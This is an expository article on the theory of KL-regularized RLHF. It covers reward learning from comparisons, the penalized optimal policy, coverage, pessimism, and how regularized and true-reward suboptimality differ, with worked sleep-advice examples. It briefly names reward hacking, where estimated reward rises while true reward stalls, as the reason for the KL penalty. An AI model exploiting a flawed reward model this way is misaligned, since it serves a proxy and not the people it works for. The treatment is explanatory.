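# Regularized suboptimality and true-reward suboptimality in KL-regularized RLHF

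## Learning a reward from comparisons and optimizing it under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when good behavior, such as a helpful or tactful reply, is easy to recognize but hard to write down as a rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three basic steps: developers train a model that can respond to users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against that reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training procedure became the early standard, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final optimization.

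That final optimization usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which changes which policy counts as best. Theorists working in the same mathematical setting disagree about whether to judge the trained model by the penalized objective or by true reward alone.

The model receives a prompt x drawn from a fixed distribution and produces a response a. The whole response counts as a single choice, so the problem has only one step and is called a contextual bandit. A policy π gives the probability π(a|x) of each response to each prompt, so a language model is a policy. The reference policy π_ref is the model before reward optimization, and it also generates the responses that people compare.

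We will use one of Lambert's examples throughout, in which a user asks how to sleep better. The two possible answers are a single sentence of advice and a long plan with headings and lists. Suppose π_ref gives the short answer 80% of the time and the long one 20% of the time.

### From comparisons to a reward

Labelers see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The Bradley–Terry model explains their choices by a hidden score r*(x,a), the true reward. The probability that a labeler prefers a to b is

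P(a beats b | x) = σ(r*(x,a) − r*(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the long answer has reward 1 and the short one reward 0, labelers pick the long answer 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises that to 88%, and a gap of 5 to more than 99%. The model gives every response a single number, so it cannot describe a population in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to the sleep question doesn't change the probability of any labeler's choice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) states as a lemma that two reward functions that differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt produce the same preferences. Even unlimited comparisons therefore identify r* only up to a constant per prompt. They can show that one answer is better than another, but not whether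 both are good or both are terrible. The unknown constant doesn't matter when choosing among responses to the same prompt.

To say how fast the reward can be learned, one needs some structure. The usual choice is a linear reward,

r*(x,a) = ⟨θ*, φ(x,a)⟩,

where φ(x,a) is a list of d known features of the prompt and response, and θ* is an unknown list of weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, think of φ as the output of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. They hold φ fixed for the sake of the analysis, though developers can go on training it when they fit a real reward model.

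Given n comparisons, the learner estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, taking θ̂ to be the θ that maximizes the sum of log σ(⟨θ, φ(x, winner) − φ(x, loser)⟩) over the data. The estimated reward is r̂(x,a) = ⟨θ̂, φ(x,a)⟩.

How wrong is θ̂? The answer depends on the direction in which one looks, because the data contain information only about features on which the compared responses differed. Write z for the difference in features between two compared responses, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the dataset. For the parameter error u = θ̂ − θ*, the quantity uᵀΣu is the mean squared error in the reward gaps of the pairs that labelers saw. Zhu and colleagues bound its square root. When Σ is invertible, with probability at least 1 − δ,

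√(uᵀΣu) ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant. Without invertibility, a small extra term takes care of the directions that the data miss. The error thus shrinks like √(d/n), and halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

Summaries of the rate tend to omit the factor γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), where L bounds the length of the feature vectors and B bounds the length of θ*. This factor is the slope of the logistic curve σ at a reward gap of LB. Dividing by γ multiplies the bound by about 5 when LB = 1 and by about 150 when LB = 5. The bound grows with LB because, when one answer wins nearly every time, one more win hardly helps to distinguish a reward gap of 5 from a gap of 6.

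A bound on the pairs that labelers saw is not yet a bound on a new pair. The step from one to the other is a single application of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, use to compare error inside and outside the sample. For a new pair with feature difference z,

|⟨u, z⟩| ≤ √(uᵀΣu) · √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

The first factor is the error on the data, which falls as n grows. The second measures how poorly the data cover the direction z.

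Suppose there are two features, the amount of formatting and the presence of a medical claim. The responses in each compared pair always differ by one unit of formatting, but only one pair in a hundred differs by one unit on medical claims, and the two differences are uncorrelated. Then Σ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01. If the error on the data is 0.1, the bound for a new pair that differs only in formatting is also 0.1. For a new pair that differs only in its medical claim, the bound is 1.0, ten times as large.

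### The KL penalty and the policy that it selects

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single prompt,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_a π(a|x) · log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)),

and over many prompts one takes the average. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π ever produces a response that π_ref never produces.

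In the sleep example, π_ref gives the short answer with probability 0.8 and the long answer with probability 0.2. A policy that gives each answer half the time has a KL divergence from π_ref of 0.5·log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22, using natural logarithms. A policy that always gives the long answer has a divergence of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61. Swapping π and π_ref changes the even-split result to about 0.19. RLHF uses KL(π‖π_ref), which the theoretical literature calls reverse KL.

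Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r̂(x,a)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation is over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and β is the price per unit of divergence. The usual reason for the penalty is to prevent reward hacking, in which estimated reward rises while true reward stalls or falls. Rafailov and colleagues add that it also keeps the model's answers varied.

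With β = 0.5 and rewards of 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short, the reference policy scores 0.20. Always giving the long answer also scores 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 to two decimals, because the penalty cancels the gain in expected reward. Giving each answer half the time scores 0.39, so the best policy must lie between the reference policy and always giving the long answer.

Its exact form takes a few lines to derive. Fix a prompt and any reward r. The penalized objective is the average, under π, of r(x,a) − β·log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)). Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into the average of

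−β · log( π(a|x) / [π_ref(a|x)·exp(r(x,a)/β)] ).

The bracket would be a probability distribution over responses if it summed to one. Let Z(x) be its actual sum, and divide by it. The objective becomes

β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π_r), where π_r(a|x) = π_ref(a|x)·exp(r(x,a)/β)/Z(x).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_r, so π_r is the unique optimum. It is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). Setting r to the true reward r* gives the regularized optimum π*_β, and setting r to r̂ gives the policy that training aims for. Adding a constant f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β). These factors cancel, so the part of the reward that comparisons cannot identify does not affect the optimum.

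The derivation lets π be any distribution, but a trained network only approximates π_r. The formula is also impractical to compute directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Standard practice is to run a reinforcement-learning algorithm on the reward minus the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry probability, where Z(x) cancels. They then trained the policy directly on the comparisons, with β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarization task.

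For the sleep question, with rewards 1 and 0, the optimum moves with β as follows.

| β | Probability of the long answer | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| β → ∞ | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 21.6% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.607 |
| β → 0 | 100% | 1.609 |

As β grows without limit, the optimum approaches the reference policy π_ref. As β falls to zero, it concentrates on the highest-reward response in the support of π_ref (the responses to which π_ref gives positive probability). A response outside the support keeps probability zero, however high its reward and however small β is. If rewards have no upper limit, there may be no highest-reward response. Xiong and colleagues illustrate the effect of weakening the penalty with a cloud of points in the plane, where the reward is the horizontal coordinate. As the penalty weakens, the optimal distribution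 drifts to the right and loses the shape of the original data.

The papers use different symbols for the penalty coefficient. Rafailov and colleagues and Lambert write it as β. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, write it as 1/η, so a large η means a weak penalty. If the sample size needed for a target accuracy ε grows like η/ε in their notation, it grows like 1/(βε) when the coefficient is written as β. Xiong and colleagues use η for the penalty coefficient itself, and their β multiplies a term for statistical uncertainty.

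### Coverage and pessimism

Coverage describes how well the data represent the responses a policy produces. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the simplest definition in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. A policy's coverage coefficient is the largest value of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over prompts and responses, and they apply it to the optimal policy. The all-policy coefficient is the largest such ratio over every policy in the class under study.

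A policy that always gives the long sleep answer has a coefficient of 1/0.2 = 5. If π_ref also produces a bizarre third answer once in a million times, that policy's coefficient hardly changes, but the all-policy coefficient jumps to a million because the class includes a policy that always gives the third answer. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) points out that when the optimal policy belongs to the class, its coefficient can never exceed the all-policy one. A theorem that needs only the optimal policy's coverage therefore assumes less than one that needs coverage of every policy in the class.

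With linear rewards, the quantity zᵀΣ⁻¹z from the Cauchy–Schwarz step replaces the probability ratio. It can be much smaller, since a response absent from the data may still be a mix of features that the data covers. However, the features have to be measured relative to a baseline. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1,1) and (1,0). Comparing them reveals nothing about the weight on the first feature, so without a baseline the coefficient for (1,1) can grow without bound. Subtracting (1,0) from both feature vectors makes the coefficient at most 1, because the first weight isn't needed to choose between the two responses.

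Pessimism accounts for this unevenness by replacing each estimated reward r̂(x,a) with a lower score. The learner subtracts an amount that grows where the data are thin, so that with high probability the score does not exceed the true reward. In the earlier example, the error bounds were 0.1 for formatting and 1.0 for medical claims. If rewards are measured against a common baseline answer, a response that differs from it only in formatting, with an estimated reward of 0.9, scores 0.8. One that differs only in an unusual medical claim, with an estimated reward of 1.2, scores 0.2. A pessimistic learner therefore picks the first response, whereas a learner that maximizes r̂ picks the second. The deduction is harder to compute in practice, because the version in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) requires the size of the estimation error and the coverage coefficient of every candidate policy.

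## Three ways to measure how far a learned policy falls short

Training on an estimated reward r̂ produces a policy π̂, and r̂ is never exactly right. To say how much the error costs, one has to decide how to score π̂ and what to compare it with. Theorems about RLHF use two scores. The true value J(π) is the expected true reward of a policy's responses. The regularized value subtracts the penalty:

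J_β(π) = J(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Both scores use the true reward r*, so developers, who have only r̂, cannot compute either one exactly.

Consider again the user who asks how to sleep better, now with three possible answers. The reference policy gives a sentence of sound advice 90% of the time, a full plan 9% of the time, and an answer built on a false medical claim 1% of the time. The true rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0. The reward model scores the first two answers correctly, but it has seen few false medical claims and gives the third answer a reward of 2. In symbols,

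π_ref = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), r* = (0.5, 1, 0), r̂ = (0.5, 1, 2).

With β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the true reward and rescaling gives the regularized optimum π*_β, which produces the three answers about 85.4%, 14.1% and 0.6% of the time. Using r̂ instead of the true reward gives the learned policy π̂, which produces them about 82.3%, 13.6% and 4.1% of the time. The true value is 0.567 for π*_β, 0.547 for π̂, 0.540 for the reference policy, and 1 for a policy that always gives the full plan.

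### The three gaps

The **regularized gap** is J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂), which is how far the learned policy falls short on the penalized objective. It is never negative, because π*_β maximizes J_β. In the example the two regularized values are 0.553 and 0.507, so the gap is 0.046. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines suboptimality this way for a one-step problem in which the learner observes noisy rewards directly. When the learner chooses a new policy in every round, the paper adds up the gaps and calls the total the KL-regularized regret.

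The **true-reward gap to the regularized optimum** is J(π*_β) − J(π̂). It still compares the learned policy with π*_β, but leaves out the KL penalty. In the example this gap is 0.567 − 0.547 = 0.020. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to use this gap. The paper studies writing assistants whose users correct the drafts, and it evaluates them by how much the users have to edit. A developer may accept the regularized optimum as a sensible target and still care only about the edits, since the KL penalty adds nothing to the users' work. The gap can be negative, because π*_β does not maximize true reward and a learned policy may achieve a higher one.

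The **true-reward gap to a comparator** π† is J(π†) − J(π̂). If π† always gives the best response, the gap in the example is 1 − 0.547 = 0.453, and no learned policy can make it negative. With other comparators, the gap can be positive or negative. With the reference policy, it is 0.540 − 0.547 = −0.007, so training slightly improved the model. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) leaves the choice of comparator open, so one theorem covers the best response, the reference policy and anything in between.

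*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) bounds a hybrid measure, J_β(π†) − J_β(π̂), which compares the learned policy π̂ with an arbitrary comparator π† on the regularized objective. This quantity is never larger than the regularized gap, since no comparator has a higher regularized value than π*_β.

Papers name these gaps inconsistently, so a reader has to check the definitions in each one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses "sub-optimality gap" for the regularized gap and "optimality gap" for the true-reward gap to the regularized optimum. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), which concerns methods that draw N responses and select among them, uses "sub-optimal gap" for the true-reward gap to the regularized optimum and "optimal gap" for the true-reward gap to the best policy without a penalty.

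The constant per prompt that comparisons cannot identify cancels in all three gaps, since it raises the value of every policy equally.

### The regularized gap is a KL divergence

With the true reward r*, the formula for the penalized objective from the previous section reads, for a single prompt,

J_β(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*_β).

At π = π*_β the divergence is zero, so the best regularized value is β·log Z(x). Subtracting the regularized value of π̂ leaves

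J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) = β·KL(π̂‖π*_β).

Averaging both sides over prompts gives the general identity. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) lists it as a standard fact, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves it for an arbitrary policy as part of a lemma on the optimum. The identity therefore holds regardless of how training produced π̂ or whether training converged.

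The example gives a check. When π̂ is the exact optimum for r̂, the ratio π̂/π*_β equals exp((r̂ − r*)/β) times the ratio of the two normalizing sums. Therefore

β·KL(π̂‖π*_β) = E_π̂[r̂ − r*] − β·log(Ẑ/Z),

where Ẑ is the normalizing sum for r̂. The only error in r̂ is 2 units on the third answer, which π̂ gives with probability 0.041, so the first term is 0.082. The sums are Ẑ = 1.802 and Z = 1.738, which makes the second term 0.036. The difference is 0.046, as before.

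The identity shows that the regularized gap measures how far the learned policy π̂ is from π*_β, so it penalizes any departure, even one that raises true reward. The gap is an average over responses sampled from π̂, so an error matters more on responses that π̂ produces often.

The regularized gap can also be infinite. Misra and colleagues describe a policy that matches π*_β except that it gives a small probability to a response that π_ref never produces. If that probability is 1%, their bound limits the increase in expected cost to 2% of the largest possible cost, but the KL divergence and the regularized gap are both infinite. Ji and colleagues point out that a normalized policy of the form π_ref·exp(r̂/β) avoids this when r̂ is bounded, because it gives zero probability to any response that π_ref never produces. A policy produced by another procedure may give such a response positive probability.

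Liu (2026) gives the corresponding identity for problems with many steps in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, crediting it to earlier work. The suboptimality is β times the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences between π̂ and the optimal policy at the states π̂ visits. Equivalently, it is β times a single divergence between whole trajectories. With one step, the sum has one term and the identity reduces to the formula above.

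### From the regularized gap to true reward

To pass to true reward, write each true value as a regularized value plus the penalty that it omitted: J(π) = J_β(π) + β·KL(π‖π_ref). Doing this for π*_β and for π̂, and subtracting, gives

J(π*_β) − J(π̂) = [J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂)] + β·KL(π*_β‖π_ref) − β·KL(π̂‖π_ref).

The first term on the right is the regularized gap. The second adds back the optimum's penalty, and the third removes the learned policy's penalty, which does not measure the quality of its answers. For β = 1, this gives 0.046 + 0.014 − 0.040 = 0.020. About half of the regularized gap here comes from the learned policy having moved farther from the reference than the optimum did.

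Misra and colleagues use the same split, written for costs. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also uses it, but prints the two KL terms with the wrong signs. The definitions in that paper lead to the signs used above. With the printed signs, the example would give 0.072 instead of 0.020. The error doesn't affect the bound that follows, because the Cauchy–Schwarz step bounds the absolute value of the KL difference.

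The formula also shows that the true-reward gap to the regularized optimum is negative when the learned policy's penalty exceeds the optimum's by more than the regularized gap. Suppose the reward model now scores the false medical claim correctly at 0 but overrates the full plan, giving it 2 instead of 1. With β = 1, the resulting policy gives the full plan 31% of the time, against 14% for π*_β. Its regularized gap is 0.091, twice that of the policy learned when the reward model overrated the medical claim. But its true value is 0.652, above the regularized optimum's 0.567.

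Here are these policies side by side at β = 1, with the reference policy and the policy that always gives the full plan.

| Policy | True value | KL from the reference | Regularized gap | True-reward gap to π*_β | True-reward gap to the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized optimum π*_β | 0.567 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 | 0.433 |
| Reference π_ref | 0.540 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.460 |
| Learned, overrates the medical claim | 0.547 | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.453 |
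| Learned, overrates the full plan | 0.652 | 0.190 | 0.091 | −0.084 | 0.348 |
| Always gives the full plan | 1.000 | 2.408 | 1.961 | −0.433 | 0 |

In this example, ranking the four policies other than the regularized optimum from best to worst by regularized gap gives exactly the reverse of their ranking by true reward, though this does not hold in general. With β = 1, always giving the full plan incurs a penalty of 2.408 but gains only 0.46 in reward over the reference. Someone who believes that β measures a real loss from leaving the reference should accept the ranking by regularized gap, but someone who adopted the penalty only as a precaution against errors in r̂ has no reason to accept it.

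A small regularized gap does put a limit on how much true reward can differ. For rewards between 0 and R, Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference in expected reward between two policies by R times the square root of half their KL divergence. Combined with the identity, this gives

|J(π*_β) − J(π̂)| ≤ R·√( [J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂)] / (2β) ).

In the first example, the right side of the bound is 0.15 and the actual difference is 0.020. Because the bound is two-sided, a policy with a tiny regularized gap is neither much worse nor much better than π*_β. The bound does not determine how good π*_β itself is.

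For that, one needs a comparison with some other policy π†. Its true value is J_β(π†) + β·KL(π†‖π_ref), and J_β(π†) is at most J_β(π*_β). The true value of the learned policy is at least J_β(π̂), because its own penalty is never negative. Subtracting the second bound from the first,

J(π†) − J(π̂) ≤ [J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂)] + β·KL(π†‖π_ref).

The first term is again the regularized gap, which better data can reduce. The second term is β times the KL divergence of the comparator from the reference, and it remains even if r̂ equals r*. For a comparator that always gives one response, this term is β·log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of that response. It is 2.4β when p is 0.09 and 13.8β when p is one in a million. If the reference never gives the response, the term is infinite and the inequality provides no information.

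This second term appears in published theorems. For example, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* sets β = 1/√N for a dataset of size N. Its bound on the true-reward gap to π† contains KL(π†‖π_ref)/√N, which equals β·KL(π†‖π_ref).

The inequality is valid but often very loose. At β = 1, with the full plan as comparator, it bounds the gap by 0.046 + 2.408 = 2.454. The actual gap is 0.453, and no gap could exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Most of the slack comes from replacing J_β(π†) with J_β(π*_β), which is 1.961 higher here. The remaining 0.040 is the learned policy's own penalty. Subtracting both amounts from the bound gives the exact gap, but they usually can't be included in a theorem that holds for every reward function.

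With a perfect reward model and β = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.24 and becomes informative. But lowering β may increase the regularized gap when r̂ contains errors, so the best β balances the two terms.

### The same reward model at four values of β

The next table returns to the example in which the reward model overrates the false medical claim. It varies β and keeps the data, rewards and reference policy the same.

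| β | True value of π*_β | True value of π̂ | Regularized gap | True-reward gap to π*_β | True-reward gap to the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.553 | 0.546 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.454 |
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.453 |
| 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.516 | 0.219 | 0.089 | 0.484 |
| 0.25 | 0.712 | 0.199 | 1.123 | 0.513 | 0.801 |

At β = 2 the learned policy gets little more than half of the available reward, and its gap to the best response is 0.454, even though its regularized gap is only 0.015. Raising β to 10 shrinks the regularized gap to 0.002, while the gap to the best response rises slightly to 0.459. The reward model is as wrong as before, but the strong penalty keeps both π̂ and π*_β close to the reference, so the two policies nearly coincide regardless of r̂. Ji and colleagues warn that when a learner chooses a new policy in every round, an algorithm with very low regularized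 regret may still be far from optimal on ordinary regret, which counts only reward. They expect the two measures to differ greatly when the penalty is strong and to be close when it is weak.

In the top two rows, going from β = 2 to β = 1 triples the regularized gap, from 0.015 to 0.046, but the true value of the learned policy rises slightly, from 0.5455 to 0.5474. Anyone who chose between the two policies by their regularized gaps would pick the one with less true reward. Regularized gaps at different values of β can't be used to rank policies, because each row compares π̂ with a different optimum and weights the divergence penalty differently. The optimum's true value rises from 0.553 to 0.712 down the table. A developer who wants to compare training runs with different penalties needs a fixed score, such as true value or the gap to a fixed comparator.

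The bottom row also has a regularized gap larger than 1, although no response has a true reward above 1. In that row, the learned policy gives the false medical claim 72% of the time. Its true value is 0.199 and its penalty is 0.709, so its regularized value is −0.510. The optimum's regularized value is 0.612. By the conversion formula, lost true reward accounts for 0.513 of the 1.123 gap, and the rest is the extra penalty for moving far from the reference without benefit.

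### The untouched reference policy

When β is large, even an untrained policy can have a small regularized gap. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, and the developer collects no comparisons and releases π_ref unchanged, its regularized gap is at most R²/(8β).

The proof begins with the KL identity, taking π̂ = π_ref. The gap is β·KL(π_ref‖π*_β). Since π*_β = π_ref·exp(r*/β)/Z, the logarithm of π_ref/π*_β is log Z − r*/β, and averaging it over π_ref gives

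J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π_ref) = β·log E_ref[exp(r*/β)] − E_ref[r*],

where E_ref is the average over responses from the reference policy. Zhang arrives at an equivalent formula by writing the optimal regularized value as the reference policy's mean reward plus β times this divergence.

Let m be the reference policy's mean reward. Moving it inside the exponential turns the right side into β·log E_ref[exp((r* − m)/β)]. Hoeffding's lemma bounds such an expression. If a random variable X lies in an interval of length R, then for every number s,

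log E[exp(s·(X − E[X]))] ≤ s²R²/8.

The reason is short. Call the left side ψ(s). Both ψ and its first derivative are zero at s = 0. Its second derivative is the variance of X after reweighting the probabilities by exp(sX), and a variable confined to an interval of length R has variance at most R²/4 under any weights. Integrating R²/4 twice from zero gives s²R²/8. Putting X = r* and s = 1/β, and multiplying by the β in front, gives

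J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π_ref) ≤ β · R²/(8β²) = R²/(8β).

For several prompts the bound holds for each one, and therefore also on average.

In the three-answer example, R = 1. At β = 2, the bound on the reference policy's regularized gap is 0.063 and the actual gap is 0.006. At β = 0.25, the bound is 0.5 and the gap is 0.072. The reference policy has a smaller regularized gap than the learned policy at all four values of β in the table, even at β = 2 and β = 1, where training raised true reward.

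The bound is much closer to the regularized gap when the reference policy is split evenly between the worst and the best response. With two responses worth 0 and 1, each produced half the time, and β = 2, the reference has a regularized gap of 0.0619, just below the bound of 0.0625. Its true-reward gap to the best response is 0.5. As β grows, the ratio of the regularized gap to R²/(8β) approaches 1 in this case, so no constant smaller than 1/8 would work for every problem.

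This gives a quick test for any theorem that guarantees a regularized gap below some target ε. If β is at least R²/(8ε), the reference policy already meets the target, so meeting it requires no data. With R = 1 and ε = 0.05, this happens when β is at least 2.5.

Liu proves the version for sequential problems, where rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is γ, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps. The reference policy's regularized gap is at most H³/(8β) from any starting state. The proof applies Hoeffding's lemma at every state. The optimal value of each available action lies between 0 and H, so each state contributes at most H²/(8β), and summing over steps with discounting multiplies this bound by H. Setting H = 1 gives the one-step bound for R = 1. Liu uses the result to restrict the targets to which his lower bound on the number of samples needed for learning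 applies. The lower bound cannot hold for target gaps of H³/(8β) or more, because a learner can achieve them by returning π_ref without drawing any samples.

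## Why the regularized gap can shrink faster than the true-reward gap

Suppose a developer keeps β fixed and collects more comparisons. The reward model's error typically falls like 1/√n in the number of comparisons n. The true-reward gap to the regularized optimum π*_β falls at the same rate, but the regularized gap falls like the square of the error, or 1/n. Theorists usually express this as a sample complexity, the number of samples needed to bring a gap below ε, which grows like 1/ε² for the true-reward gap and like 1/ε for the regularized gap.

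### The effect of a small reward error

Let δ = r̂ − r* be the error on each response, and let π̂ be the exact optimum for r̂. If δ is small compared with β, then for a single prompt

regularized gap ≈ Var(δ)/(2β),

true-reward gap to π*_β ≈ −Cov(r*, δ)/β.

The variance and covariance are over responses sampled from π*_β, averaged across prompts if there are several. The variance is never negative, but the covariance can have either sign and is positive when the reward model overrates the better responses.

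The regularized gap is quadratic in the error δ because the linear terms cancel. The gap equals β·KL(π̂‖π*_β), where π̂ is π*_β reweighted by exp(δ/β). Let ψ(t) = log E[exp(tδ/β)], with the expectation under π*_β. The KL divergence is then ψ′(1) − ψ(1). For small errors, ψ(t) ≈ t·E[δ]/β + t²·Var(δ)/(2β²), so the linear terms cancel and the KL divergence is approximately Var(δ)/(2β²). The true-reward gap keeps its linear term because, to first order, the reweighting changes expected true reward by Cov(r*, δ)/β.

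Because π*_β maximizes J_β, moving the policy a small distance away from it lowers J_β only in proportion to the square of that distance. But π*_β does not maximize true reward, so the same move generally changes true reward in proportion to the distance itself, and raises or lowers it depending on the direction.

In the sleep question with two answers, the reference policy now gives the long plan and the short answer equally often. The true reward is 1 for the long plan and 0 for the short answer, and β = 1. The regularized optimum gives the long plan 73.1% of the time, so its expected true reward is 0.731. The reward model scores the short answer correctly but the long plan incorrectly.

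| Error on the long plan | True-reward gap to π*_β | Regularized gap |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −0.0192 | 0.00095 |
| −0.1 | +0.0201 | 0.00101 |
| +0.01 | −0.00196 | 0.0000098 |
| −0.01 | +0.00197 | 0.0000099 |

For the larger errors, the approximations give 0.0197 and 0.00098, close to the actual values. Overrating the long plan raises true reward and underrating it lowers true reward, but both errors lower the penalized objective by about the same amount. When the error shrinks by a factor of 10, the true-reward gap shrinks by a factor of 10 and the regularized gap by a factor of 100.

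The previous section used Pinsker's inequality to bound the true-reward gap by a multiple of the square root of the regularized gap, which turns a 1/n rate into a 1/√n rate. This loss of speed is real, because the bound is close to the actual change in true reward. In the top row, the bound is 0.0218 and the actual change is 0.0192.

The regularized gap also counts errors that don't affect true reward. If the two answers were equally good, an error of 0.1 on one of them would leave true reward unchanged but produce a regularized gap of about 0.0012.

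### Errors that average out

If errors of +0.1 and −0.1 were equally likely, the average true-reward gap in the example would be only about 0.0005, because the gains cancel most of the losses. The average regularized gap would be about 0.001. Both averages are proportional to the square of the error, so with an unbiased reward estimate both gaps fall like 1/n on average. Maximum-likelihood estimates of a Bradley–Terry reward have some bias, but in well-behaved problems it shrinks like 1/n, which is fast enough that both average gaps still fall like 1/n.

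Most theorems in this literature bound the gap with high probability instead. Such a bound can fail on at most, say, 5% of datasets, and a developer has only one dataset. Suppose the error on the long plan is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The average true-reward gap is still about 0.0005, but the gap exceeds 0.034 on one dataset in twenty. A 95% guarantee can't go below 0.034, because lucky errors on other datasets don't offset the error on this one. Reducing the standard deviation tenfold, to 0.01, lowers that limit about tenfold, to 0.0032, so the guarantee improves only in proportion to 1/√n.

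Pessimism reduces this averaging by design. If the best responses are rare in the data, a pessimistic learner underestimates their rewards, and the covariance between r* and δ is negative on average.

The 1/√n rate applies to a developer who optimizes r̂ with the same β that defines π*_β, not to every algorithm. If the error in the example is never larger than 0.1, the developer can train with β = 0.9 instead of 1. In the worst case, the estimated reward of the long plan is 0.9, and dividing by 0.9 recovers π*_β exactly. With the opposite error, the policy gives the long plan 77.2% of the time. For any error in this range, the true-reward gap to π*_β is therefore never positive, and the regularized gap, still measured at β = 1, is at most 0.0045. This works because a learned policy can earn more true reward than π*_β, which would be impossible if the comparison policy always gave the best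 response.

### How the faster rate entered the theory

Earlier analyses of the regularized gap arrived at 1/ε², the same rate as without a penalty. Their argument starts from the fact that π̂ scores at least as well as π*_β when r̂ replaces r* in the penalized objective. It follows that

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[δ] − E_π*[δ],

where π* is short for π*_β. As Zhao and colleagues recount, the older proofs then bounded the two expectations separately. This gives 2C times the average absolute error under π_ref, where C is the all-policy coverage coefficient. In the example with an error of 0.1, C is 2 and the average absolute error is 0.05, so the bound is 0.2.

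But the two policies are nearly identical, so the two expectations nearly cancel. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* combines them into one sum over responses of the reward error times the change in probability. Both factors are proportional to δ, so the sum is proportional to δ². In the example, the sum is 0.1 × 0.0192, or 0.0019, twice the actual gap.

An exact formula is also available. Let π_s be π*_β reweighted by exp(sδ/β), so that π_s moves from π*_β to π̂ as s goes from 0 to 1. Then

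regularized gap = (1/β) · ∫₀¹ s · Var_s(δ) ds,

where Var_s is the variance under π_s. Zhao and colleagues use a simpler version, 1/β times the variance under a policy somewhere between the two. Their lemma presents it as an equality, but for small errors it is twice the true value, so it should be read as an upper bound.

Let w be the difference between the largest and smallest values of δ. As in the proof for the untouched reference policy, the variance in the formula is at most w²/4, so the regularized gap is at most w²/(8β). The older inequality also bounds the gap by w, which is the smaller bound once w exceeds 8β. If w falls like 1/√n, the regularized gap is therefore at most on the order of the fast rate 1/(βn) or the slower rate 1/√n, whichever is smaller.

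### How many comparisons the regularized gap requires

Zhao and colleagues prove that the same pattern limits every algorithm. Let N be the number of reward functions needed to approximate every candidate reward to within ε. With d linear features, log N grows roughly in proportion to d. For any ε below 1/256, any β below 1/4 and any algorithm, they construct a preference-learning problem that requires at least on the order of

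min( log N/(βε), log N/ε² )

comparisons to reach a regularized gap of ε. They prove the same bound for learners that observe noisy rewards directly. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the two expressions are 10,000·log N and 1,000,000·log N, so the theorem requires only the smaller number. The expressions are equal when ε = β. A developer who wants a gap larger than β gains nothing from the 1/(βε) rate.

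To show that the faster rate is achievable, they analyze an algorithm with two stages:

1. Collect comparisons of responses from π_ref, fit a reward to them, and compute the policy that is optimal for it.
2. Collect more comparisons using responses from this intermediate policy, refit the reward on all the data, and output the optimal policy for the new estimate.

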